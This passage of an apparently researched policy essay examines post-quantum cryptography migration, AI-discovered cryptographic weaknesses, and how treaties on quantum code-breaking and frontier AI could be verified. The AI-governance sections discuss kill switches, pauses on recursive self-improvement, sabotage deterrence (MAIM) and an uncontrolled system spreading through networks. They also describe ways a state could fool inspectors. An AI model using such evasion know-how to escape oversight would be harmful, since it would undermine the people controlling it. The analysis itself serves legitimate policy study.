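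Żarski and colleagues find that organisations can replace key agreement now with little difficulty, but that signatures and low-power devices remain hard. An elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420. The difference is negligible for a laptop but significant for a battery-powered sensor on a slow radio link. Every certificate authority, browser and website also has to support the new signatures before anyone can switch off the old ones.

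The new methods may have weaknesses too, since nobody has proved them secure against every quantum or ordinary computer. SIKE, once a promising candidate, fell to an attack on an ordinary computer in 2022. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on a small test version of HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering. The attack recovered a key in under four hours on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July. In this case AI helped defenders by exposing a flaw before any system in use depended on the method.

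Two precautions reduce the risk that a replacement will fail. A hybrid scheme uses an old and a new method together on the same connection, so an attacker has to break both. Engineers can also build systems that let them change the encryption method without replacing the equipment, an approach called cryptographic agility.

### What AI companies found

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that, in their current assessment, the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

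The accompanying guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not say anyone has broken these methods. For systems that cannot yet migrate, it suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. These could help if attacks by ordinary computers improve modestly, but they would do little against a quantum computer, because attacking the longer key takes 2,043 logical qubits instead of 1,399.

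Many people confused the warning with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research bears on the new encryption rather than the old, because it concerns lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For real keys it is much slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic said that the result had no practical consequences today but lowered its long-term confidence in lattice-based cryptography.

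A US official said that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

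Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" is narrower than it may sound, since it excludes a threat that is widespread but a year away, or immediate but limited to a few systems.

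The companies' plans suggest that they take the findings seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves. This is consistent with elliptic curves being affected but does not confirm it, because P-256 is also vulnerable to quantum computers and the companies had to replace it anyway.

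If AI can weaken encryption on ordinary computers, a government that bases the timing of its migration on qubit counts may move too late. The federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 were set in June 2026, before the agencies' warning. Amodei sees a gap of six to 12 months between American and Chinese models. If that gap also holds for mathematical discovery, which is uncertain, Chinese developers could find the same weaknesses during 2027, about three years before the first federal deadline.

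## What could be checked in an agreement on quantum computing

Inspectors could begin checking an agreement on AI by counting chips. A treaty to limit code-breaking quantum computers would also need something inspectors could count, but its few advocates have not yet identified what that would be.

### An atomic agency for quantum technology

*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (2025), by Mauritz Kop, a legal scholar who founded Stanford University's Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, is the fullest proposal. It proposes a UN treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would agree not to spread certain high-risk quantum technologies and would later negotiate limits on weapons that use them. They would keep the right to peaceful research, and those that complied would get access to less sensitive technology. A country's duties would depend on how advanced its research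 was.

A new agency, which Kop calls the IAEA-Q, would check compliance. It would have a governing board, a technical staff and inspectors. The inspectors would analyse countries' declarations, monitor some activities remotely, visit sites "where agreed", and report their findings to the treaty's members and to bodies such as the UN.

The words "where agreed" leave open whether a country could refuse a visit. Kop's outline also sets no size threshold above which a quantum computer would count as dangerous, and it does not list the high-risk technologies. He acknowledges most of these gaps. He writes that "weaponizable" quantum technology is far harder to define than nuclear material, because algorithms, software and data are intangible. He also expects governments and companies to resist intrusive visits, and lists workable verification as a topic for further research. The proposal therefore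 has the IAEA's structure but no equivalent of its accounts of nuclear material. Kop's more modest suggestions, such as a non-binding UN declaration and confidence-building measures, could go ahead without such accounts.

Specialists in disarmament have proposed less. *Quantum Technology, Peace and Security* (Malekos Smith and Persi Paoli, 2024), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls for confidence-building measures but doesn't describe any. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a study for SIPRI, proposes no limit on quantum computers, and Krelina expects attempts to separate civilian from military development to fail. He suggests that countries share data from quantum sensors, test the sensors together and agree on how to calibrate them. Confidence-building measures for code-breaking are harder to devise, because a government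 gains most from a code-breaking machine if nobody else knows it exists.

Governments also have little wish to hold back. In *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, Brussels consultant Ferrazzini (2025) advises Europe to invest faster and set up diplomatic frameworks for managing the risks, but does not suggest slowing down.

### What an inspector could count

The number of physical qubits is a poor guide to what a machine can do. By 2021 the Canadian company D-Wave had a machine with over 5,000 qubits, while Google's best-known processor had 53 (Krelina, 2021, *Quantum Technology for Military Applications*). A simple limit on qubits would have restricted D-Wave's machine before Google's, even though D-Wave's was an annealer, which looks for good solutions to problems such as scheduling and cannot run Shor's algorithm.

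A limit can also become too generous within a few years. A limit of one million physical qubits would have looked safe in 2019, but by May 2025 it would have allowed a machine big enough to break RSA-2048. Owners might get around a limit by linking several smaller machines, once engineers can connect quantum processors well enough.

Logical qubits would be a better measure, but an inspector cannot see them. The operator decides in software how many physical qubits to combine into each logical one, and can change this between jobs. An attacker can also use fewer logical qubits by running a longer calculation. One attack that Babbush and colleagues designed at Google needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million operations of the most resource-intensive kind. They compare it with a published design that needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion such operations. A treaty would therefore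 have to limit both the number of logical qubits and the number of operations.

Inspectors could measure a machine's error rate only by running test programs on it, but the owner could make it perform badly during the tests by slightly mistuning the signals that control the qubits. Inspectors could therefore learn very little from a bad result, although a good one would prove that the machine was accurate.

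Equipment is easier to inspect. Superconducting qubits work only within a small fraction of a degree of absolute zero, so they are kept in dilution refrigerators, which few companies make. These refrigerators need helium-3, a gas that comes mainly from the decay of tritium, which governments produce for nuclear weapons. Helium-3 is the nearest thing in quantum computing to enriched uranium because it is scarce, measurable and available from only a few suppliers. But a refrigerator recycles its helium-3, so one delivery can last for years. Physicists and makers of radiation detectors also use the gas.

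Counting refrigerators would also miss quantum computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms, which, as Krelina notes, are cooled with lasers. A treaty that relied on counting refrigerators would therefore give anyone running a secret programme a reason to build these machines instead. Lasers are too common in factories, hospitals and telephone networks for inspectors to track them all, and trapped ions can also serve as magnetic sensors or clocks. Babbush and colleagues name companies working on five kinds of hardware and think it is too early to say which will succeed first.

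Power use might reveal a large machine but not a small one. Suppose that one refrigerator holds 1,000 qubits and draws 30 kilowatts with its electronics. Half a million qubits, about what Google's attack needs, would take 500 refrigerators and 15 megawatts, enough that satellites and electricity records could help reveal the machine. The 30,000 or so "cat" qubits in the most optimistic design would take 30 refrigerators and 0.9 megawatts, less than a cluster of 1,000 AI chips uses. Better engineering could reduce both figures.

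Specialist staff are scarce too, and intelligence agencies can watch where they work and what they publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today, because companies also keep results secret for commercial reasons. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum laboratories to disclose less as their machines approach commercial use.

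### A breach that nobody notices

An inspector who found a large quantum computer would still have to work out whether its owner used it for chemistry or for code-breaking. Google's faster attack would take about 18 minutes, so a laboratory could run it and return to chemistry long before the next visit.

Most users will probably rent time on quantum computers over the internet, as Krelina expected in 2021. A treaty could require operators to check who their customers are and keep records of the programs they run. These rules would hinder criminals, but a government with its own machine could avoid them. Cryptographers have also developed blind quantum computing, which lets a customer run a program without the operator learning what it does.

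Countries can detect most nuclear tests from far away, but the sender of a message couldn't notice a government decrypting a copy it recorded years ago. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of a code-breaking quantum computer could be a theft of cryptocurrency. Even a theft might be hard to identify, since the rightful owner of long-untouched bitcoins could have found an old key and moved them.

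Babbush and colleagues also warn against waiting for someone to break a small key in public. Once engineers know how to build larger machines, little time may pass between breaking a 32-bit elliptic-curve key and breaking a 256-bit one. They expect that latecomers might attempt a rapid breakout in the final stages, perhaps with stolen designs. Inspectors could therefore have very little warning.

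### What export controls already cover

Governments have already set thresholds for quantum computers, for the less ambitious purpose of controlling exports. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on exports of quantum computers and related equipment, materials and software. The rule considers both the number of qubits and their error rate. It covers a machine with 34 to 99 physical qubits only if its two-qubit operations fail no more than once in 10,000 times. It covers larger machines even at higher error rates, and any machine with 2,000 or more qubits except annealers.

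These thresholds are far below what code-breaking needs. They are tolerable in a rule that requires exporters to apply for a licence, but a treaty that banned machines above them would shut down much of today's industry.

Countries usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members draw up common lists of military and dual-use goods and enforce them through their own laws. It works by consensus, has no inspectors and does not include China. In late 2023 Russia blocked proposals to add quantum computers and their components to the lists, according to Krelina, and many countries then acted separately. Britain added them to its national list in March 2024. Late that year China introduced licensing rules for quantum computers, communications hardware and cooling equipment.

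Krelina reports that this patchwork has created uncertainty for companies and researchers who work across borders, but gives no figures for cancelled projects or delayed machines. The controls cover technical data and advice as well as equipment, and universities find it hard to tell which exchanges need a licence. Some scientists and companies have complained that governments did not fully explain the new rules. New Chinese restrictions have also made collaboration harder in sensitive areas. Kop fears that American controls could make China more self-sufficient and provoke it to restrict exports of critical minerals.

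Export licences could give a future inspectorate some useful records of who bought refrigerators and other specialised parts. But they cover only goods and knowledge that go abroad, so they don't restrict what the United States and China, the countries most likely to build a code-breaking machine, do at home.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

In March 2026 Google published an estimate for its attack on elliptic-curve encryption but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Babbush and colleagues thought that releasing them could help an attacker. An estimate without evidence, however, might have looked like scaremongering, particularly to owners of cryptocurrency, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the circuits' size and accuracy without seeing them.

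The proof concerns the most demanding step of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve, which the full attack repeats 28 times. An ordinary computer can simulate this step. Google wrote a checking program, which it made public, and ran it on the secret circuit. The program first calculated a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so that Google could not swap it for another later. It then used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test sums, checked that the circuit got them all right, and counted the qubits and operations. Google published a short proof, which anyone can verify, that the program had run correctly.

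The circuit determined the test sums, so Google could not choose easy ones. The large number of tests also prevented Google from trying repeatedly until a faulty circuit passed by chance. A circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of sums would pass 459 tests about one time in 100, so a cheat could keep making small changes to it until a version passed. Its chance of passing 9,024 tests is less than one in 10³⁹.

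The proof is therefore strong evidence that Google has a circuit for this step that needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million resource-intensive operations, and that gives the right result at least 99 per cent of the time. The resources needed for the whole attack can be worked out from this using methods that other researchers had already published. But the proof does not show that anybody can build the machine, or that half a million physical qubits would be enough, because this depends on how well the hardware works. An error in the checking program could also make the proof unreliable. Since the proof relies on elliptic curves, someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

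The secrecy may not have gained defenders much time, given how soon outside researchers published a comparable design.

Under a treaty, a laboratory could use the same technique to prove that every program in its records stayed below an agreed size, without showing the programs to a rival. The proof would cover only the records the laboratory supplied, so inspectors would still need a tamper-proof recorder on the electronics that control the machine and a way to find undeclared machines. They also could not test most programs as thoroughly as Google tested its circuit, because ordinary computers cannot simulate the most valuable quantum programs.

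### Quantum sensors for nuclear inspectors

Quantum technology could also help inspectors check nuclear agreements. Quantum sensors use single atoms or other very small systems to measure magnetic fields, gravity or radiation very precisely. Malekos Smith and Persi Paoli suggest that these sensors could detect nuclear material from further away, find smaller traces of it in samples and measure declared stocks more accurately. They think sensors on satellites might eventually detect nuclear activities.

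In the imaginary plutonium plant used earlier to explain the IAEA's accounts, halving the measurement error would raise the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 26 to 64 per cent. But a sensor could not remove every source of error, such as plutonium stuck in pipes it cannot reach.

The evidence for these uses is thin. Malekos Smith and Persi Paoli rely mainly on an article about submarines and another by the consultancy McKinsey. Krelina finds few systematic comparisons between quantum sensors and the instruments that inspectors already have, and recommends making such comparisons before anyone writes the sensors into a treaty.

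Some of these sensors could make arms control harder by exposing the hidden submarines that let countries disclose their missile silos safely. Malekos Smith and Persi Paoli suggest that gravity sensors could reveal a submarine's mass. This may be very difficult, because a submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces and so hardly changes the pull of gravity. Sensitive magnetic detectors may be a more realistic threat to submarines.

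### If everyone changed their encryption

Countries can protect future messages with post-quantum cryptography, which is a strong argument that no treaty is needed for that purpose. It is also much easier to check that a country has switched to the new methods than to check that it has no secret quantum computer. Anyone can connect to a public website and see whether it accepts them, although military and other internal networks are harder to test.

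Migration cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A treaty could protect them only by delaying the first code-breaking machine until the secrets no longer mattered, and it would have to constrain the intelligence agencies most skilled at hiding such a machine. Migration also cannot protect bitcoins whose owners have lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues discuss a legal system of "digital salvage" for these coins, similar to the rules for sunken treasure, so that the money does not all go to criminals and hostile states.

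The new encryption could prove weak, and it would not address other military uses of quantum technology. Krelina points out that quantum computers may speed up research on proteins, which could help people develop biological weapons as well as medicines. A treaty on code-breaking would not cover this use either.

Countries that are late to adopt quantum-resistant encryption would be the most exposed. Krelina warns that code-breaking machines could widen the intelligence gap between advanced states and poorer ones, and recommends UN programmes and development aid to help with the transition. An agreement on such help would not need to limit qubits or send inspectors into laboratories. But the governments best able to pay for it include some with powerful code-breaking agencies, which benefit when other countries' encryption is weak.

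## The arguments for and against a nuclear template

Kop's quantum agency is based on an idea that people in AI had already made popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. No treaty has limited how far developers may advance frontier AI, so nobody can argue from experience. The debate consists of judgements by company heads, politicians, political scientists and nuclear specialists, who each know only part of the problem well.

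### A treaty with inspectors

In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This body would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power and could restrict how developers used the results. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the agency as a guide too.

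Altman repeated the proposal in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July Hassabis was proposing a standards body led by the United States, a less international approach. Frontier developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

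American politicians have taken the idea further than the companies have. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders broke with both parties that April by calling for cooperation with China. Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, now makes the most detailed case in Congress for cooperation.

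On 20 September Khanna said that an agreement should include international supervision, controls in data centres and ways to verify compliance, according to El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026). He also wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency under a treaty, VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports. By December his proposals included a global pause on AGI and recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself), compulsory audits and "kill switches", according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

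Supporters of an international agency also point out how much other countries depend on Washington. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) gives an example from mid-2026, when the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline with an export-control order, then let about a hundred American institutions use it two weeks later. Britain and the United States already test frontier models by agreement with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 countries should not get the same assurance from UN staff.

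These proposals use the IAEA's name for quite different jobs. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, separate two kinds of nuclear verification that people in AI often mix up. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Arms control treaties let rival powers check that each keeps to agreed limits.

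An exact copy of the IAEA would therefore do much of its work in countries that do not build frontier AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a scheme closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* describes the proposal in a summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, apparently by Panda and Christopher LaRoche. Such a scheme could stop dangerous AI from spreading, but the United States and China could keep racing as long as both qualified. Khanna's treaty would restrict both countries, so START is a better precedent for it than the IAEA.

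Khanna's ban on self-improvement also needs a definition. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he describes the technology as AI that trains itself without people, and says it does not exist yet. But Amodei says AI already plays a growing part in building its successors. A company could let AI do nearly all the research and keep one person in charge to stay within the law.

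Negotiators could draw an arbitrary line. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with a range of 500 kilometres, although a missile with a range of 499 is almost as dangerous. An AI treaty could require a fixed delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, as Amodei has suggested for American law. That would settle the definition, but inspectors would still have to see what the company was doing with its models, which is much more intrusive than measuring a missile.

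China's consent is a harder problem. Khanna calls losing the AI race to China a "nightmare" and wants the United States to stay ahead, so Beijing could see his pause much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. He replies that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to a closed society. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that Chinese leaders see it that way. He concedes that no comprehensive treaty will come soon with Trump in office, and proposes a working group of American and Chinese experts for now.

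### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The theory is untested, though all three men know the AI industry from the inside. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, when the paper was published.

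The threat works only if a rival detects the project in time. Satellites can spot a huge new data centre, and spies may learn what it is for. But a government could start automating AI research on chips it already has, without any change visible from outside.

The rival also needs a clear red line. Identifying "a bid for dominance" requires a judgement about intentions, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether one had begun. Breaches of a limit on computing power are easier to detect, but better algorithms would make the limit out of date. A ban on fully automated AI research more directly addresses what Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but violations are much harder to detect from outside.

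Finally, the threat has to be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating actions, from covert interference with a training run, through cyberattacks on power or cooling, to physical attacks on data centres. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A state can deny covert sabotage, but the victim may repair the damage quickly. A missile strike would do more damage and could start a war between nuclear powers.

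Suppose dominance is worth V to a state, the state loses L if sabotage stops its project, and the chance of sabotage stopping it is p. In this simple model, the threat of sabotage deters the state only if p is above V/(V + L). When V and L are equal, p has to be above 50 per cent, and when V is nine times L, it has to be above 90 per cent. But if a rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project, an 80 per cent chance of then recognising the danger and an 80 per cent chance of then stopping it, p is only 51 per cent.

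Nuclear deterrence can work with a much lower chance of retaliation, because an attacker risks losing its own cities. If C, the loss from retaliation, is 99 times V, the value of the prize, a 1 per cent chance is enough. A state whose project is sabotaged normally loses only the project, so the threat of sabotage is less likely to deter it when the winner takes all. Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but that the leader in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may have no such reason for restraint.

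A defender of MAIM can reply that a bigger prize also makes the threat more believable, because a state facing permanent subordination would take great risks to prevent it. This is a good defence of the threat's credibility, but it also implies a greater danger of war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government might bomb a data centre to stop a capability that its rival was far from achieving. If Fearon is right that AGI could not safely disarm a nuclear power, V is smaller than assumed in the theory, which makes deterrence easier but also less necessary.

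Mueller lists three ways for a state to avoid a preventive attack on its AI projects. It can hide and protect them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through openness and shared technology. Hiding and protecting a project lowers p, and so does companies' work to protect their models from theft. A state cannot easily threaten retaliation when nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Reassurance would require some of the same openness as a treaty.

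The nuclear record only partly supports the case for sabotage. The Foreign Affairs essay overstates the effect of Israeli air strikes when it credits them with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme as well as Syria's. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then built the secret enrichment plants that inspectors found ten years later. After the strikes on Iran in 2025, the IAEA lost track of uranium it had been checking closely. In both countries, the attacks damaged nuclear plants but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. An AI project could recover faster than a nuclear programme if its staff and a copy of its model survived, since it could move to any data centre with enough chips.

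### Preparing before politics allows it

Panda and McKeon think domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, though technology has also limited it. They expect the same for AI, but still advise researchers to prepare the technical work before an agreement looks likely. They also want an exchange between verification experts. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, argues instead that countries reached nuclear agreements "largely because of technology".

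Each view is supported by different treaties. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in 1972, so SALT would have been almost impossible to check without satellites. Inspectors for the INF Treaty mainly needed tape measures, scales and permission to enter, and only the permission was new. Preparation makes sense under either view, because a political opening may be short and New START showed that tested methods save years.

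Some of this preparation has begun. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses data on past arms control agreements to compare how intensively governments verified them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), by the organisers of a new initiative, argues that governments, companies and security experts should shape the technology together before today's choices limit later options. For example, a manufacturer can build location checks into new chips much more easily than a government can find and modify millions of chips already sold.

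Daley describes a more modest agreement than Khanna's. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power, and a joint office would compare records from the chips with other evidence. The agreement would not limit capability, but it would give each side a warning, which could spare both an expensive emergency response to a surprise.

Daley also explains why even this could fail. Suppose two countries each report only their total chip use every month. Neither can rule out a hidden run by the other, so each asks for detailed records. Each might use AI tools to work out valuable secrets from the other's records, so both insist on blurring their own. The doubts return, and opponents of the agreement demand still more access. Better detection can therefore make the secrecy problem worse.

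Better software may partly solve this problem. A Lawfare article on AI verification points out that a human inspector remembers what he sees, whereas both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it keeps and reports only what the check requires. This helps only if both governments trust the computers that run the program. Software also cannot make a leader want an agreement, and Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting monopoly has no incentive to warn its rival.

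Much of the immediate work is domestic. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China the government has more power over companies, but several agencies share the job and none specialises in AI safety. Even willing governments would struggle to provide useful information through the new incident channel.

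The main weakness of starting small is that it may take too long. Most of the nuclear systems took between seven and 14 years from first proposal to working checks, while Amodei fears a far more dangerous incident within six to 12 months. If he is right, expert exchanges may produce little before it happens. But a comprehensive treaty would presumably take even longer, so his timetable is at least as strong an argument against waiting for one. It better supports laws that each country can pass alone.

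### Why sceptics expect no treaty

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors write that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. This overstates the agreement, because Brundage thinks IAEA-style verification might work. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe make the fullest case against applying traditional arms control to AGI with their "dead zone" argument.

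They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for systems that met the standard and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

A cartel could reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's civilian data centre for a weapons project. But a government that wanted to hide a military system could run an unmarked copy of the same model on ordinary chips. Vaynman and Volpe's incentives work best for companies that sell to the cartel's members, so a Chinese company that sells mainly at home would have little reason to join unless Beijing did. The scheme largely doesn't address the race for more capable models, and agreements among American companies could raise antitrust problems.

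Other sceptics doubt that China would keep its word. Senator Banks's office (2026) objects that calls for arms control ignore the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception and non-compliance". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has similar doubts. Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, interviewed arms control negotiators who also expected no treaty between the United States and China. Negotiators know how governments bargain, which matters a great deal if Panda is right that the main obstacles are political. But their experience is with other weapons, so they cannot know from it how the two governments would react to a serious AI accident.

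Distrust alone is a weak reason to expect no agreement. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, yet the two countries later agreed on START. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too, since the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that inspectors could not find a small secret project, because a promise not to run one would then depend on trust, and there is very little of it.

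Kreps questions whether governments should want to slow down. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage replies that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. The missile gap supports part of Kreps's argument, because American ignorance about Soviet missiles encouraged an enormous build-up. But satellites cleared up that uncertainty, which a faster arms race would not have done, so the example supports openness more than speed.

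### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. A comparison is more useful when it examines each of the features that made nuclear agreements possible.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the technology** | Nine governments | Mainly companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |
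| **What inspectors can count** | Missiles, warheads, uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| **Civilian value** | Large for nuclear energy, almost none for bombs | Large, often from the same models that armies use |
| **Speed of change** | New weapons and plants take years | New models appear every few months |
| **Visibility of use** | An explosion is unmistakable | A cyberattack or secret research may go unnoticed |
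| **Shared danger from accidents** | Fallout crosses borders, and a false alarm could start a war | An uncontrolled system could spread through networks everywhere |
| **What countries without it are offered** | Help with nuclear energy in return for inspections | Chips and models, increasingly through rival blocs |

Most of these differences make an AI agreement harder. A president who agreed to dismantle missiles could order his own armed forces to do it, but an American president who agreed to limit AI would have to restrain private companies, probably through Congress, and their investors would lose money. Limits on frontier models would meet further resistance because they would also restrict products that people want. AI also advances so quickly that a rule could be out of date by the time the legislature approved it.

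Private ownership of data centres does not by itself rule out a nuclear-style agreement, because the United States and China could require the owners to admit inspectors, as governments already do with private reactors. Nuclear agreements also rely on the scarcity of nuclear material. It is much harder to find a substitute for that scarcity in AI, because each copy of a model is as useful as the original.

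The risk of accidents gives AI rivals more shared interests than nuclear rivals had. Neither the United States nor China wants an uncontrolled system attacking its networks, whichever country built it. Nuclear energy offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, and Sweden raised the alarm after detecting radiation. By that September, countries had agreed on an international convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents whose effects might cross borders. A similar convention on AI accidents would improve warnings without slowing development, and it would not require countries to have equal capabilities or count each other's models.

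The convention came quickly because the accident had already happened. The Foreign Affairs essay observes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and that the incidents disclosed so far are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure. It argues that waiting for a worse one would be too dangerous. Its view is reasonable, but a disaster smaller than Hiroshima may change public opinion. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people and still led to the hotline.

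The essay also credits much of the nuclear success to pressure and luck. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to give up early weapons programmes with security guarantees, access to markets and threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped mainly because of cost. A treaty modelled on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not reproduce these conditions. Washington has some comparable influence over countries that need advanced chips, but much less over China, which is building its own.

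Countries without nuclear weapons received a clear offer, though many complain that the nuclear powers have neglected their side of it. For AI, the United States and China are making competing offers. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries they could not belong to both its AI coalition and China's. About two dozen had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, models and critical minerals. One of them, Kazakhstan, had also joined the Chinese group. During the Cold War, the superpowers competed for allies but cooperated to stop them from getting the bomb. Washington's approach gives third countries a reason to accept American conditions but makes common rules less likely.

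### Export controls, biological weapons and chemical weapons

Agreements outside the nuclear field are also possible models. Wasil and colleagues, who are AI governance researchers, compared the IAEA and the START treaties with agreements on export controls, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They conclude that strong verification is essential. The differences between the five cases are instructive, but they cannot establish this conclusion, because governments may accept inspectors most readily where they have least to hide.

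Export controls need the least agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a stricter Cold War body that closed in 1994. It has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia can keep blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. A smaller group of chip-producing countries could avoid that problem and slow other countries' access to chips, but its members could still race at home.

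The Biological Weapons Convention covers the material most like an AI model. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so its current stock is a poor guide to what it could have next month. Much of the knowledge and equipment used to make biological weapons also has medical uses. The convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add formal checks, partly to protect company secrets and partly because it thought violators could still hide illegal work.

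The Soviet Union ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991 that eventually employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification, though if the American objection is right, inspectors might have missed much of the programme anyway.

The case should also worry anyone who relies on whistleblowers to enforce an AI treaty. If Biopreparat employed an average of only 10,000 people, it went 16 years, or 160,000 person-years, before such a defection. That rate is about 800 times lower than the 0.5 per cent a year assumed in the earlier example. The Soviet Union controlled its citizens unusually tightly, but a government hiding a superintelligence project would have every reason to do the same.

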